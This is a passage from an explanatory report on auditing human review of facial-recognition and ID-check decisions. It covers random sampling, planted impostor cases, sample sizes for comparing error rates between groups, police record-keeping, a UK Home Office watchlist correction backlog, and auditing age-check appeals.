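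3. The auditor takes random samples of the applicants whom the software passed, whom reviewers passed and whom reviewers rejected.
4. A second reviewer decides the sampled cases without seeing the score or the original decision.
5. For every disagreement and some of the agreements, an investigator looks for new evidence of the true answer, such as the portrait held by the passport office.
6. The auditor works out how often decisions were reversed and how often they were wrong, in each direction and for each group of applicants.
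7. The auditor compares the mistakes with the time that reviewers spent on each case.
8. Some months later, the auditor finds out what happened to the sampled applicants, including any fraud, complaints or successful appeals.

Planting 300 impostors instead of the 100 in the earlier example gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers pass 14% of them, their true pass rate for impostors like these is probably between 10% and 18%, a range of 8 points instead of 13. The planted cases have to be as difficult as real ones, though, or the reviewers will look better than they are.

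The second review measures consistency, which can be high even when nobody is paying attention. Two reviewers who each reject 2% of applicants at random would agree about 96% of the time. Two attentive reviewers can also agree because the same lookalike fools them both, so the investigator needs to check some of the cases where they agreed.

Comparing error rates between groups takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an error rate of 2% in one group and 4% in another, an auditor needs about 1,100 people from each. An audit with 100 people in each group could easily miss the difference. The groups should come from the random samples rather than from appeals, because a low rate of successful appeals in one group may only mean that its members find it harder to appeal.

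Time per case is most useful for finding decisions made too quickly for a real review, such as an approval one second after the file opened. It is a poor measure of quality, since the Sydney passport officers spent much longer than students on the photographs and were no more accurate.

The extra reviewing for this audit would be manageable. The three samples and 600 planted cases, half of them impostors, would add 1,500 reviews. At five minutes each, these would take 125 hours, compared with about 908 hours for the ordinary reviews. The investigator's work would add to this total, and comparing small groups would require larger samples.

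The results could show whether human review is worth having. Suppose the auditor finds four impostors among the 300 applicants whom reviewers passed. That suggests about 127 impostors among all 9,517 passed applicants, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 320. The whole range is below the 450 or so at which review stops saving money in the example, so the service could keep its reviewers with some confidence.

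### Following cases to their outcome

Police often can't trace what happened after a search. In its response to the inspection, Big Brother Watch warns that when forces don't log searches, people could become suspects without any record of why. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

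The inspectors singled out West Yorkshire's FaceReveal software as an effective way to manage and analyse searches. A complete record would link each search to the person an operator put forward, the corroborating evidence, any arrest and the final result, including when investigators cleared that person without an arrest.

The number of errors that staff report depends on whether they have a way to report them. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes an example that did not involve facial recognition. In October 2024, the Home Office introduced a border watchlist system called Helios. Staff could not correct records themselves and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. In the first ten days, they sent 87 requests for corrections to a team that could no longer make them.

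The Home Office opened a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. An auditor who relied on the number of reports made before the system opened would have badly underestimated the problem.

The government plans to create an oversight body with the power to pause police use of facial recognition, and to require independent evidence that the technology doesn't discriminate. That evidence would be more useful if it also included operators' results on planted searches.

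### Auditing age-check appeals

A platform that deletes each ID image two days after an appeal can still audit its decisions. For example, it could have a second reviewer check ten random appeals a day before it deletes the images. After 30 days, it would have checked 300 decisions without keeping any image longer than usual.

An audit should sample successful appeals as well as refused ones. A second reviewer may also accept a borrowed passport that the first accepted, so the platform also needs test appeals from people whose ages it knows. Adults could submit their own documents, including less common ones. Teenagers could, with their parents' permission, submit the document of an older relative who has agreed to help.

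If reviewers refused 20 of 100 test adults, the platform could look at the reason in each file. Some reviewers might have misjudged a genuine document, which training or a better screen could address. Others might have believed the applicant but had no authority to accept a letter from a college, and then the platform would need to change its rules.
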